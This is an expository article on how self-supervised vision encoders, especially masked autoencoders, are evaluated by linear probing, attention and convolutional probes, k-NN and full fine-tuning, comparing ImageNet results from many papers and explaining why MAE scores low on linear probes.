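# Linear Probing, Convolutional Probing and Full Fine-Tuning as Tests of Self-Supervised Representations

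## What is being tested, and the three ways to test it

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. In computer vision the result is usually an encoder, a network that turns an image into a set of vectors, and researchers judge it by how well those vectors or the encoder's weights serve a task that has labels. The tests differ in how much they train on top of the encoder or inside it, and the choice of test can change the score substantially. One example is the masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by filling in the missing parts of images. *Attention, Please!* (Psomas, Christopoulos et al., 2025) lists two scores for a mid-sized MAE encoder, ViT-B, on ImageNet, the usual benchmark of labelled photographs. A single linear layer trained on the frozen encoder's output classifies 67.7% of the photographs correctly. After full fine-tuning, which trains every weight of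 the encoder further on the labels, the model classifies 83.6% correctly.

The two figures come from different experiments. Psomas and colleagues ran the linear test themselves but took the fine-tuning figure from the paper that introduced the method, *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* by He, Chen and colleagues (2021), which used a different training set-up, for instance in how it distorted the training images. He and colleagues also ran a linear test on ViT-B and got 68.0%, so the gap is nearly the same within one laboratory's results, although those two tests also used different training recipes.

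### Why an encoder has no accuracy of its own

We measure a classifier's accuracy by comparing its predictions with labels. An encoder pretrained without labels outputs vectors instead of class predictions, so we cannot mark its outputs right or wrong.

The loss that pretraining minimizes is a poor measure of how good a representation is. MAE's loss measures errors in pixels, while other methods' losses measure how well vectors agree, so their values can't be compared. Even within one method, a lower loss can come with a worse representation. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* compares hiding patches at random with keeping one patch in every four in a regular grid. The grid made the task easier, giving a lower training loss and sharper reconstructions. But the ViT-L encoder trained with it scored 66.0% on a linear probe, against 73.5% with random hiding, and 84.0% against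 84.9% after fine-tuning.

So the encoder has to be tested on a labelled task, most often ImageNet-1K. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*) collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had crowd workers check them. Each image has one label from a list of 1,000 classes. Since 2012 the set has held 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images. Its classes include 120 breeds of dog, so a good score requires some fine distinctions. The labels are fairly clean; the team found five errors when it checked 1,500 test images by hand.

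Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's highest-scoring class matches the label. Random guessing gets 0.1%. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) defines the complement, top-1 error, as the proportion of images a model classifies wrongly. That paper used the validation images as its test set in most experiments, and He and colleagues also report validation accuracy. On 50,000 images, an increase from 67.7% to 83.6% means the model classifies about 7,950 more images correctly.

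MAE pretrains on the ImageNet training photographs without their labels, then trains on the same photographs with labels for the test. Neither stage uses the validation photographs, so an ImageNet score measures how well the encoder performs on new photographs similar to those it was trained on. This is an easier test than one on photographs of different subjects.

### How a masked autoencoder learns

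The encoder is a Vision Transformer (ViT), which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced for image recognition. The ViT splits an image of H × W pixels into square patches of P × P pixels, giving N = HW/P² patches. A 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives N = 196, in a 14 × 14 grid. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A linear layer maps these to a vector of the model's working width, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position in the image.

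The vectors then pass through a stack of identical blocks. In each block, an attention step mixes information between the vectors, and a small two-layer network processes each vector separately. ViT-B has 12 blocks, a width of 768 and about 86 million weights. ViT-L has 24 blocks and a width of 1,024, and ViT-H has 32 blocks and a width of 1,280.

MAE pretraining, as He and colleagues set it out, takes one image through the following steps.

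1. It picks 75% of the patches at random and removes them. Of the 196 patches, 147 go and 49 stay.
2. The encoder processes the 49 visible patches, together with one extra vector that belongs to no patch. It gets no placeholder for the missing ones.
3. A small decoder, by default 8 blocks with a width of 512, receives all 196 positions. At the visible positions it gets the encoder's output, and at each hidden position it gets the same learned vector, the mask token, plus a marker of the position.
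4. The decoder predicts the 768 pixel values of each hidden patch, and training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to reduce the error.

Fuller, Lowe and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Swingers*, write the loss as

L = (1/|M|) · Σ ‖x̂ᵢ − x̃ᵢ‖²

where M is the set of hidden patches, the sum runs over the patches i in M, x̂ᵢ is the prediction for patch i, and x̃ᵢ is the true patch after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The visible patches do not count towards it.

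Hiding a large share of the patches matters because neighbouring patches look alike. If only a few were missing, the network could fill them in by extending nearby lines and textures, without learning anything about objects. He and colleagues found that the linear score of ViT-L rose from 54.6% to 73.5% as they hid more of the image, while the fine-tuning score was good whenever 40% to 80% of the patches were hidden. Leaving the hidden patches out of the encoder also speeds up pretraining. Training ViT-L for 800 passes through the data took 15.4 hours on 128 TPU-v3 cores, against 42.4 hours when the encoder also processed mask tokens.

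After pretraining, the researchers discard the decoder. All the tests that follow evaluate only the encoder, which now receives unmasked images.

### What the encoder hands over

For each image, ViT-B then outputs 196 patch tokens, one vector per patch, which still form a 14 by 14 grid. It also outputs the class token, the extra vector from step 2. Each vector has 768 numbers, so a single photograph becomes 197 vectors, or about 151,000 numbers in total.

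A simple classifier needs one vector per image, which can be the class token or the average of all the patch tokens (global average pooling). In Dosovitskiy and colleagues' original design, the class token summarizes the image because supervised training attaches the classifier to it. In MAE, however, no part of the loss applies to the class token directly, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*. He and colleagues call it a dummy token, which they added so that the encoder would fit the ViT design, and report that averaging works about as well. Psomas and colleagues also found similar results on the frozen ViT-B, with 67.7% for the class token and 66.7% for the plain average.

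Joint-embedding methods, the other large family, are designed to build the summary. They make two altered views of one photograph, for example by cropping it differently and changing its colours, and train the encoder to give both views similar vectors. An encoder could do this by returning the same vector for every image, a failure called collapse. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) divides the safeguards against collapse into explicit ones, where the loss pushes the vectors of different images apart, and implicit ones, which are built into the architecture. MoCo v3 uses an explicit safeguard and DINO an implicit one. On the project page of *Attention, Please!* (2026), Psomas and colleagues write that joint-embedding methods gather information in a class token or pooled token, whereas masked modelling leaves it spread over the patch tokens. In their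 linear test, a DINO ViT-B scored 77.3%, almost ten points above MAE. In He and colleagues' comparison after fine-tuning, DINO scored 82.8% and MAE 83.6%.

### Three tests and two questions

A **linear probe** freezes the encoder's weights and trains one linear layer on one vector per image. For each of the 1,000 classes, the layer computes a weighted sum of the vector's 768 numbers and adds a constant. The class with the highest total is the prediction.

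A **convolutional probe** also keeps the encoder frozen, but it trains a small convolutional network on the patch tokens, arranged in their 14 by 14 grid. The network slides small filters over the grid to combine each token with its neighbours, and it has non-linear steps that a linear layer lacks. Attention probes, which learn a weighted average of the patch tokens, are closely related.

**Full fine-tuning** adds a new classifier to the pretrained encoder and trains both on the labeled data. Partial fine-tuning is a compromise that trains only the last few encoder blocks and the classifier.

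Psomas and colleagues distinguish two things these tests measure. A test with a frozen encoder measures the quality of the encoder's vectors as they are, while fine-tuning measures how useful the pretrained weights are as a starting point for a new task. Because fine-tuning changes the vectors the encoder produces, a high score cannot show that the original vectors were good.

The answer to the first question depends on what "contain" means. A linear probe detects only information that a weighted sum can extract from a single vector. It can miss information in the patch tokens or in non-linear combinations of values, which is a large part of why MAE does badly on linear probing. A convolutional probe reaches more of that information, but the larger the trained head, the more of the performance may come from the head rather than the representation.

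A fine-tuning score, which addresses the second question, means little unless we know what the same network reaches from scratch. He and colleagues trained a ViT-B from random weights on ImageNet labels and reached 82.3%, so MAE pretraining adds only 1.3 points to get to 83.6%. Larger models benefit more, with pretraining raising accuracy from 82.6% to 85.9% for ViT-L and from 83.1% to 86.9% for ViT-H. Because most of the fine-tuned accuracy is reachable without pretraining, the 16-point gap between linear probing and fine-tuning does not measure quality in the MAE vectors that the linear probe missed.

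### Where MAE stands now

MAE dates from 2021 and no longer leads the field. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Lowe, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) calls joint-embedding methods such as DINOv3, a descendant of DINO, the most powerful for images at present. *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes MAE as a widely used reference point despite stronger successors. Fuller and colleagues note that MAE is still used on satellite images, time series and 3D point clouds, and credit its modest memory needs and stable training.

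Researchers still pick MAE to represent its family of methods. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) chose MAE and DINOv3 as their two cases and trained both on ImageNet-1K alone. Their ordinary ViT-L baselines got 60.28% for MAE and 83.40% for DINOv3 on a linear probe. Much of that difference is due to the short MAE run, which made about 160 passes through the data. Kaiming He and colleagues trained the same size of model for 1,600 passes and got 75.8%, still well short of DINOv3.

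People tend to choose different models depending on which of the two questions they care about. According to Yang and colleagues, those who want a ready-made encoder typically use DINO and its extensions, while MAE often initializes models that will be fine-tuned. Lowe and colleagues go further and write that MAE models cannot reasonably be used without fine-tuning. That seems too strong even given their own results, in which a frozen MAE ViT-B scores 67.2% with a linear probe but 76.0% with an attention probe.

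Models trained by pixel reconstruction can still get strong linear scores on some tasks. Yang and colleagues trained Pixio, an enlarged MAE with a deeper decoder, larger masked blocks and eight class tokens, on two billion web images. They froze it and trained a linear layer to estimate the distance to each point in indoor scenes, a task that depends on fine spatial detail. On the NYUv2 data set, Pixio's typical error was 0.366 metres, compared with 0.559 for a somewhat larger DINOv3 model.

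## Linear probing: one trained layer on a frozen encoder

A linear probe on ImageNet takes five steps.

1. Crop a labelled training image to 224 × 224 pixels and run it through the frozen encoder.
2. Reduce the encoder's output to one vector, z, which is either the class token or the average of the patch tokens.
3. Normalize z, usually by shifting and scaling each of its numbers to have mean 0 and variance 1 across images.
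4. Compute Wz + b, which gives one score per class, turn the scores into probabilities, and adjust W and b to make the correct class more probable. Repeat over the whole training set, typically for 20 to 100 epochs (passes through the images).
5. Run the validation images through the encoder and the trained layer, and report top-1 accuracy.

Step 4 is multinomial logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) uses that name for it.

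### The formula and its optimum

The matrix W has one row, w_c, for each class c, and b has one number, b_c. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_c = exp(w_c · z + b_c) / Σ_k exp(w_k · z + b_k)

For an image of class y, the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y. It is 0 when the layer gives the correct class a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Substituting the formula for p_y gives

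−log p_y = −(w_y · z + b_y) + log Σ_k exp(w_k · z + b_k)

Because the encoder is frozen, z is constant and only W and b vary. The term −(w_y · z + b_y) is linear in them. The logarithm of the sum is convex, meaning its graph never curves downwards in any direction. The training loss averages these expressions over all images, so it is convex too, and if no small change to W and b lowers the loss, no larger change will either. Full fine-tuning has no such guarantee, because z then depends on millions of other weights that are also changing.

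There are two complications. Adding the same vector to every row of W changes none of the probabilities, so many versions of W tie for best. Also, if some linear layer classifies every training image correctly, multiplying its weights by a larger number always reduces the loss, which then has no minimum at any finite W. A small penalty on the size of the weights solves both problems. Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *geo-eval-harness*, compared 100 encoders on satellite and aerial images and minimized

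mean cross-entropy + ‖W‖² / (2Cn)

where n is the number of training images and a larger C means a weaker penalty. For each C there is exactly one best W. They found it with L-BFGS, an algorithm that uses all the training vectors at every step and needs no search for a learning rate (the size of the training steps). They fitted 40 values of C between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁴ and kept the one with the best validation score, which took seconds per data set once they had stored the vectors.

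ImageNet probes usually take many small steps instead, each on a batch of images, and stop after a fixed number of epochs, whether or not the layer has reached the optimum. The score therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the encoder. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* averages over five probes per encoder, each with a different random seed. The seeds would make no difference if every probe reached the optimum.

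### Normalizing the features

He and colleagues put a batch-normalization layer without trained weights between the encoder and the linear layer. It replaces each number z_j with (z_j − μ_j)/σ_j, where μ_j and σ_j are the mean and standard deviation of that number across images. The probe is still linear, because a plain linear layer with different weights would give the same scores:

w · (z − μ)/σ + b = (w/σ) · z + (b − w · (μ/σ))

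Normalization divides each element separately, so it doesn't let the layer separate any classes that it couldn't separate before, but it does make good weights easier to reach. The gradient for the weight w_j is proportional to z_j, so an encoder with outputs ten times larger needs a different learning rate. A few large features in a vector can also dominate training while the weights on the small ones barely move. With normalized features, He and colleagues could use one learning rate for all their MAE variants.

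The size of the effect depends on the encoder. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (2024) reports that batch normalization greatly raised linear accuracy for SimSiam (a joint-embedding method) and MaskFeat (a masked one), whose features vary in scale, but made no difference for DINO. Lee, Yoon and colleagues found in *Rethinking Evaluation Protocols of Visual Representations Learned via Self-supervised Learning* (2023) that linear scores were very sensitive to training settings and that batch normalization made them much more stable. Batch normalization also resolved inconsistencies between the linear probe and the k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) test, which trains nothing and classifies an image by the labels of the most similar training images.

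Another option is to measure the means and variances once, in advance. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) does this on ImageNet and then uses a learning rate of 0.005 for every model. Without normalization, comparing encoders at a single learning rate partly measures how large their outputs are.

### Class token or patch average

Lowe and colleagues trained separate linear probes on the class token and the average of the patch tokens from the same encoders. For the MAE ViT-B, the class token scored 67.2% and the average 66.1%. For a DINO encoder of the same size, the scores were 77.5% and 71.4%. DINO's score drops much more with the average because its loss trains the class token directly. DINO's lead over MAE is 10.3 points with the class token and 5.3 with the average.

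The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Lowe and colleagues applied batch normalization to the average but layer normalization to the class token. Layer normalization rescales each vector by its own mean and standard deviation.

The quality of an MAE's class token can also vary between training runs. Lowe and colleagues trained small MAE encoders (ViT-S) for 300 epochs in two experiments. In one, the class token scored 47.0%, against 44.7% for the average of the patch tokens. In the other, the class token scored 35.9% against 43.2% (means over three seeds), and its score varied more between seeds than that of the patch average. The class token may be less consistent because no part of MAE's loss applies to it.

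Researchers differ on which number to report. Lowe and colleagues give the higher one in their main results. The public leaderboard of *Attention, Please!* is stricter. Contributors must use the class token if the encoder has a usable one, and must decide this from the architecture, not from the scores. Taking the higher score favours encoders that have two vectors over those that have one. I-JEPA, for example, which predicts the vectors of hidden regions instead of their pixels, has no class token.

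### Learning rate, schedule and augmentation

Probe settings that suit one encoder may not suit another. *Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025) reports that DINO's linear-probe settings gave a new group of joint-embedding models much lower scores than their k-NN results suggested. It adds that recent papers on similar methods try between 30 and more than 100 configurations per encoder. *Self-Supervised Learning of Structured Dynamics from Videos* (2026) trains 16 probes in parallel, with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.5, and Lowe and colleagues try 25 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. Such searches add fairly little computation because most of it is in the pass through the encoder, which all the probes can share.

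The recipe matters even with a search. Lowe and colleagues retested the same encoders with the recipe from the I-JEPA paper, which trains for 50 epochs instead of 20, uses much larger batches and lighter augmentation, and picks the best of 24 heads. Some of these heads take the joined outputs of the last four blocks, so their z is four times as wide. The table shows the top-1 accuracy of five encoders, in percent.

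| Encoder | 20 epochs, patch average | 20 epochs, class token | I-JEPA recipe, patch average | I-JEPA recipe, class token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE ViT-S | 47.0 | 49.8 | 50.5 | 53.0 |
| MAE ViT-B | 66.1 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 68.9 |
| MAE ViT-L | 73.0 | 75.5 | 75.0 | 76.9 |
| data2vec 2.0 ViT-L | 70.5 | 72.7 | 77.9 | 77.5 |
| DINO ViT-B | 71.4 | 77.5 | 74.8 | 77.7 |

The DINO class token gained only 0.2 points, while the MAE encoders gained between 1.4 and 3.5. data2vec 2.0, a masked method that predicts a network's internal vectors, changed the most. Using the better vector in each case, its ViT-L scored 2.8 points below MAE with the 20-epoch recipe and 1.0 point above it with the I-JEPA recipe. The new recipe changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the gains came from the longer schedule and how much from the wider z.

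Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, found an even larger effect on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes. They pretrained a ViT-B MAE for 200 epochs and tested it with two probes:

- A probe of 50 epochs with batches of 256 images scored 47.6%.
- A probe of 90 epochs with batches of 16,384 images, which follows the recipe of He and colleagues, scored 61.5%.

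Another of their encoders, pretrained for 641 epochs, scored 51.4% with the short probe and 59.1% with the long one. It ranked first by 3.8 points with the short probe but second by 2.4 points with the long one. Each score comes from one run on 5,000 validation images, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 points from sampling alone.

The long probe trained for more epochs but made only about 630 updates, while the short probe made about 25,000. The long probe's learning rate was also 64 times higher, so the extra epochs alone don't explain its higher score. Both probes minimized essentially the same convex loss on the same frozen encoder. Their scores would have been nearly equal if both had reached the optimum, so at least one stopped well short of it.

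Augmenting the probe's training images had a smaller effect. Medina Moreira and colleagues repeated the 50-epoch probe with a fixed central crop instead of random crops and flips. Accuracy rose from 40.0% to 42.0% for an encoder pretrained with a new random mask each time, and from 25.3% to 26.2% for one that reused the same mask for each image. A fixed crop also gives each image a single z, which the researcher can compute once and store. With random crops, the encoder must process the images again in every epoch.

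These differences make it risky to compare linear-probing scores from different papers. Lehmann and colleagues cite an audit of 152 papers on satellite-image models, which found 47 cases where papers reported scores at least five points apart for the same model, benchmark and type of test.

### Why regularization hurts here

Regularization stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. He and colleagues use a lot of it in fine-tuning, but report that it generally harms linear probing. For the probe, they set weight decay to zero and turn off mixup (blending two images and their labels), cutmix (pasting part of one image into another), drop path (skipping random parts of the network) and colour changes. They keep random cropping.

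They don't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that fine-tuning tends to overfit while linear probing underfits. A fine-tuned ViT-L has about 300 million trainable weights and can memorize much of the training set, so regularization helps it generalize. A linear layer on a ViT-B has about 0.8 million and can't memorize 1.28 million photographs, so regularization makes its underfitting worse. Weight decay pulls W away from the values with the lowest cross-entropy. Mixup and cutmix make the layer fit vectors of composite images that never appear in validation, and the frozen encoder can't adapt to them.

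This applies to large labelled sets, and even there mild regularisation seems to do little harm. Lowe and colleagues kept some weight decay and colour changes in their 20-epoch probes and got 67.2% for the MAE ViT-B, compared with the 68.0% that He and colleagues got. With few labels, a linear layer can overfit too. For 19 tasks with 1,000 training images each, Lowe and colleagues had to search a much wider range of weight decay, from zero to 3.0. Lehmann and colleagues chose the strength of their penalty separately for each model and data set.

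### Nearest neighbours: the test with nothing trained

The k-NN test replaces the linear layer with a vote. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* describes a common version:

1. Run all the training images through the frozen encoder and store their vectors with their labels.
2. Compute the vector z of a validation image and its cosine similarity to each stored vector z′, which is z · z′ / (‖z‖ ‖z′‖).
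3. Take the k most similar training images and predict the label that occurs most often among them.

That paper tries k = 10 and k = 20 and reports the better result. Other papers give closer neighbours more weight or use Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity. The k-NN test therefore has some settings to choose, but no learning rate or schedule. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) reports k-NN scores alongside linear ones because linear scores are sensitive to their settings.

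MAE does badly with k-NN. *Attention, Please!* reports that the MAE ViT-B scores 46.1% with k-NN and 67.7% with a linear probe, while the ViT-L scores 58.2% and 76.0%. The DINO ViT-B scores 76.1% with k-NN and only 1.2 points more with a linear probe.

The difference comes from how each test uses the 768 numbers in z. Cosine similarity weights each number by its size. If the largest ones describe something unrelated to the class, such as brightness or texture, the nearest neighbours will be images that are similar in that respect. A linear layer can give those numbers a weight near zero and rely on smaller ones that distinguish the classes. A wide gap between the two scores, as for MAE, suggests that class information is present in z but does not dominate it.

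The choice of vector matters here too. For the MAE ViT-L, Lowe and colleagues got 58.3% with the class token and 41.3% with the patch average, a gap of 17 points, compared with 2.5 points between their linear probes on the same two vectors.

Across the encoders that Lehmann and colleagues tested, a linear probe scored 15.3 points higher than k-NN on average. The two tests also disagreed on how to order roughly one pair of encoders in five (Kendall's τ = 0.60).

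### What the score shows

Linear classifiers on frozen features began as a way to study a network's layers. In the mid-2010s, researchers trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of a convolutional network to measure how separable the classes were at each depth. The same measurement works on a ViT. In *Attention, Please!*, a linear probe on the patch tokens of the MAE ViT-B scores 45.8% after block 6 and 67.7% after block 12, the last block.

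Linear probing then became a way to compare pretraining methods. *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) calls it the common protocol and cites papers from 2014 to 2018 that used it. At the time, networks learned from artificial tasks such as predicting how far an image had been rotated or solving a jigsaw of its pieces. In *Probing the State of the Art*, Resnick, Zhan and Bruna (2019) say that researchers relied on linear probes because such different training objectives were difficult to compare directly.

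A high linear score is strong evidence that the classes are close to linearly separable in z, because the trained layer sorts new photographs correctly using only weighted sums. The score is a lower limit on the accuracy a linear layer could reach, since a better training recipe might have found a better layer. A high score doesn't guarantee that the encoder will do well on other tasks. Resnick and colleagues found that encoders with strong linear classification scores could be weak at finding when an action happens in a video, and that some with poor linear scores did well at it.

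A low score is much harder to interpret, because it may come from a poor recipe or from information in z that a weighted sum misses. Suppose z has two numbers, and an image belongs to class A when they have the same sign and to class B when they have opposite signs. No straight line separates the classes, and if all four sign combinations are equally common, the best linear layer gets only three quarters of the images right. A small non-linear network could get all of them right.

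Reducing the patch tokens to one vector can also lose information. At block 6 of the MAE ViT-B, the linear probe scores 45.8%. *Attention, Please!* reports a score 23.8 points higher for a head that learns how to weight the patch tokens, with the same encoder weights.

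## Why masked autoencoders score low on linear probes

With a linear probe on a ViT-B, MAE scores almost ten points below DINO on ImageNet, yet it comes out slightly ahead after fine-tuning. Researchers have proposed three explanations for the low linear score:

- The last blocks of the encoder specialize in reconstructing pixels, which makes their output less useful for recognizing objects.
- The patch tokens hold the information about the class, and the class token or a plain average dilutes it.
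- The encoder's features do distinguish the classes, but not in a way that a weighted sum can use.

All three could be true at once, and some experiments fit more than one of them.

### Reconstruction in the last blocks

During pretraining, the encoder and decoder form one network that maps pixels to pixels. The abstract features needed for recognition probably lie somewhere in the middle of that network. If the decoder is too small to turn these features back into pixels, the last encoder blocks have to do part of the reconstruction. A linear probe then receives features that the encoder has already partly converted back into pixels.

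He and colleagues tested the effect of the decoder by pretraining a ViT-L for 800 epochs with decoders of different depths. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent.

| Decoder blocks | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.5 | 84.8 |
| 2 | 70.0 | 84.9 |
| 4 | 71.9 | 84.9 |
| 8 | 73.5 | 84.9 |
| 12 | 73.3 | 84.4 |

Going from one decoder block to eight raised the linear score by 8.0 points and the fine-tuned score by 0.1. Fine-tuning can adapt the last encoder blocks to the new task, so their role in pretraining matters little. Similarly, narrowing the decoder from the default 512 numbers per token to 128 lowered the linear score from 73.5% to 69.1% but left the fine-tuned score at 84.9%. Decoders deeper or wider than the default didn't help, so decoder size can't explain why the default MAE still scores lower on the linear probe than MoCo v3, which reached 77.6% with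 an encoder of the same size.

Alkin, Miklautz and colleagues (2024), in *MIM-Refiner*, measured k-NN accuracy and reconstruction loss block by block through the encoder. In the early blocks both improved. In the middle blocks k-NN accuracy rose sharply while the loss hardly changed. In the late blocks the loss improved faster again and k-NN accuracy fell. The drop in k-NN accuracy was larger in deeper encoders and also appeared in CrossMAE, a variant of MAE that can use a deeper decoder.

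Linear probes on a ViT-B, however, show no sign that the late blocks damage the features. Psomas and colleagues probed the patch tokens and measured 45.8% after block 6 and 67.7% after block 12. Encoder size may explain part of the disagreement, since a ViT-B has only 12 blocks. The test probably matters too, because large features unrelated to the class hurt k-NN much more than a linear probe. If the late blocks add such features to describe pixel detail, they could make class information harder to find without removing it.

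A shift between pretraining data and test data can also make late layers worse. In *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on every layer of a ViT pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs. The more the test images differed from those photographs, the worse the last layers did compared with the middle ones. When they fine-tuned the encoder on the test data set before probing, the last layers did best. Such a shift can't explain the decline that Alkin and colleagues found, because they pretrained and tested their encoders on ImageNet. But it may be a second reason why MAE's last block is a poor choice on unfamiliar images.

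### The smallest encoders

Masked autoencoders score lowest on linear probes when the model is very small. In *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) pretrained a ViT-Tiny, which has 12 blocks and 5.7 million weights, for 400 epochs with MAE and with MoCo v3. On a linear probe, MAE-Tiny scored 23.3% and MoCo v3-Tiny scored 62.1%. After fine-tuning, MAE-Tiny scored 78.0% and MoCo v3-Tiny scored 76.8%, compared with 75.8% for the same network trained from scratch.

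Wang and colleagues compared the layers of MAE-Tiny and MoCo v3-Tiny with those of a ViT-Tiny trained on labels. They used centered kernel alignment, which measures whether two layers treat the same images as similar to each other. Only the lower layers of MAE-Tiny resembled those of the supervised network, while MoCo v3-Tiny resembled it at almost every depth. In a second experiment, they kept only the first few pretrained blocks, reset the others to random weights and fine-tuned the whole network. The lower blocks gave most of the benefit of pretraining.

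An encoder can do badly on a linear probe and well after fine-tuning because the probe uses only the top layer's output, while fine-tuning benefits from good weights lower down and can repair the top. On iNaturalist 2018, a data set of plant and animal species with 438,000 training images, MAE-Tiny scored 1.4% on a linear probe, compared with 36.2% for MoCo v3-Tiny. After fine-tuning, MAE-Tiny scored 60.6% and MoCo v3-Tiny scored 54.5%.

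The result fits the idea that the last blocks specialize in reconstruction, particularly since Wang and colleagues used a decoder with a single block. They didn't report linear scores for deeper decoders, so we can't tell how much of the failure comes from the decoder and how much from the small encoder. The higher layers of an MAE ViT-B were fairly similar to those of supervised networks, so the problem seems to be this severe only in small models.

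### How the pretraining task shapes the features

Changing the reconstruction task while keeping the decoder the same produces some of the largest changes in MAE's linear score. For example, the score rose from 54.6% to 73.5% as He and colleagues hid more of each image. At every masking ratio they tested, the fine-tuned encoder beat the 82.5% that the same network reached when trained from scratch.

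A harder pretraining task doesn't always produce better representations. When He and colleagues masked 75% of the image in large blocks instead of scattered patches, the training loss was higher, but the linear score fell to 63.9% and the fine-tuned score to 82.8%. When the blocks covered 50% of the image, the linear score was 72.3% and the fine-tuned score was 83.9%.

Giving the encoder mask tokens in place of the hidden patches during pretraining lowered MAE's linear score from 73.5% to 59.6%, but its fine-tuning score only from 84.9% to 84.2%. He and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between pretraining, where most of the encoder's input is mask tokens, and the test, where images are complete and contain none. The standard MAE has a smaller mismatch, since its encoder receives 49 patches in pretraining and 196 in the test.

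Recent theory helps to explain the effect of the masking ratio. Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *From Linearity to Non-Linearity*, studied an MAE whose encoder and decoder are both linear, so that one matrix W, their product, maps the visible pixels to the reconstruction. If each patch is hidden with probability m, the average loss over all masks for one image x is

‖x − (1−m)xW‖² + m(1−m) Σ_j ‖x_j W_j‖²

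where x_j holds the pixels of patch j and W_j the rows of W that apply to them. The first term measures the error of the average prediction. The second is the variance that random hiding adds. Writing U for (1−m)W gives

‖x − xU‖² + (m/(1−m)) Σ_j ‖x_j U_j‖²

so the second term has a weight of 1/9 when m is 10% and 3 when m is 75%. It penalizes predictions that depend on few patches. If one patch supplies a whole prediction of size 1, the sum is 1. If ten patches supply a tenth each, it is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1.

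Without masking, the second term vanishes, and the best linear network keeps the directions in which the pixels vary most. With heavy masking, it favours features that many patches share. Bisulco and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, and found that reconstructions depended on more distant pixels at higher masking ratios or larger patch sizes. Encoders trained with high masking ratios also better predicted the output of filters that cover a wide area.

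Many patches usually give evidence about an object's class, while fine texture is local. Heavier masking should therefore make class information more prominent in the output and so improve linear probe scores. This is an argument by analogy, since the model, unlike a masked autoencoder, has no non-linear layers and reconstructs the visible patches too.

The formula doesn't explain why accuracy falls again when the masking ratio gets too high. *Understanding and Enhancing Mask-Based Pretraining towards Universal Representations* (Dong, Wang and Kluger, 2025) addresses this with a linear regression that predicts one hidden feature from the others. Raising the masking ratio gives the regression more hidden targets to learn from, but also removes more of its inputs. If the features are independent, no ratio does much better than always predicting zero. If they share a strong common factor, the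 error is lowest at an intermediate ratio, which is higher for stronger factors. The resulting curves resemble those of real MAEs, including their flat stretches.

Dong and colleagues then pretrained encoders with a masking ratio drawn at random from a range, which gave better linear probing and fine-tuning results than a fixed ratio. Their theory is about how well a model reconstructs hidden features, and its link to classification is an assumption. Neither theory predicts how far MAE should fall behind a joint-embedding method.

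### Class information diluted across patches

The class token starts the same for every image and gets all its information about the image through attention. In each block it takes a weighted average of all tokens, including itself, with weights that sum to 1. Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond [cls]*, measured these weights on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In MAE encoders, the class token gave about 40–50% of its attention to itself, much more than in joint-embedding encoders.

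MAE's class token also spread the rest of its attention almost evenly over the patches. The researchers measured the spread by its entropy, −Σ a_i log a_i, where a_i is the share of attention on patch i. For 196 patches, the maximum is log 196, or about 5.28, when every patch gets the same share. The average over all blocks was 5.03 for MAE and 4.70 for DINO, roughly equivalent to even attention over 153 and 110 patches, respectively.

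Fine-tuning MAE on labels lowered the entropy of the class token's attention over the patches to the level of joint-embedding encoders, but it increased the token's attention to itself even further. The even spread of attention over the patches is therefore a more likely cause of MAE's low linear-probe scores than the token's attention to itself. An even spread mixes patches that show the object with patches that show the background.

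To test this, Przewięźlikowski and colleagues replaced the class token with a weighted average of the patch tokens z_i from the last block:

z = Σ_i s_i z_i, with s_i = exp(t(z_i)) / Σ_k exp(t(z_k))

Here t is a linear function that gives each token one score. It adds 769 weights to the 769,000 in a ViT-B's linear probe. The function t was trained together with the linear layer, using the probing recipe of He and colleagues. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent, averaged over three seeds.

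| Encoder | Patch average | Class token | Learned weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE ViT-S | 47.1 | 47.4 | 54.4 |
| MAE ViT-B | 65.8 | 67.8 | 71.6 |
| MAE ViT-L | 73.0 | 75.8 | 77.4 |
| MAE ViT-H | 73.8 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| DINO ViT-B | 71.1 | 76.6 | 75.2 |
| MoCo v3 ViT-B | 71.1 | 75.1 | 75.1 |

Pooling the patch tokens with learned weights helped every MAE encoder, but DINO and MoCo v3 gained nothing over their class tokens. It did beat a plain average of their patch tokens by about four points, so averaging dilutes the information in those tokens too. Unlike MAE's, their class tokens already select the relevant patches.

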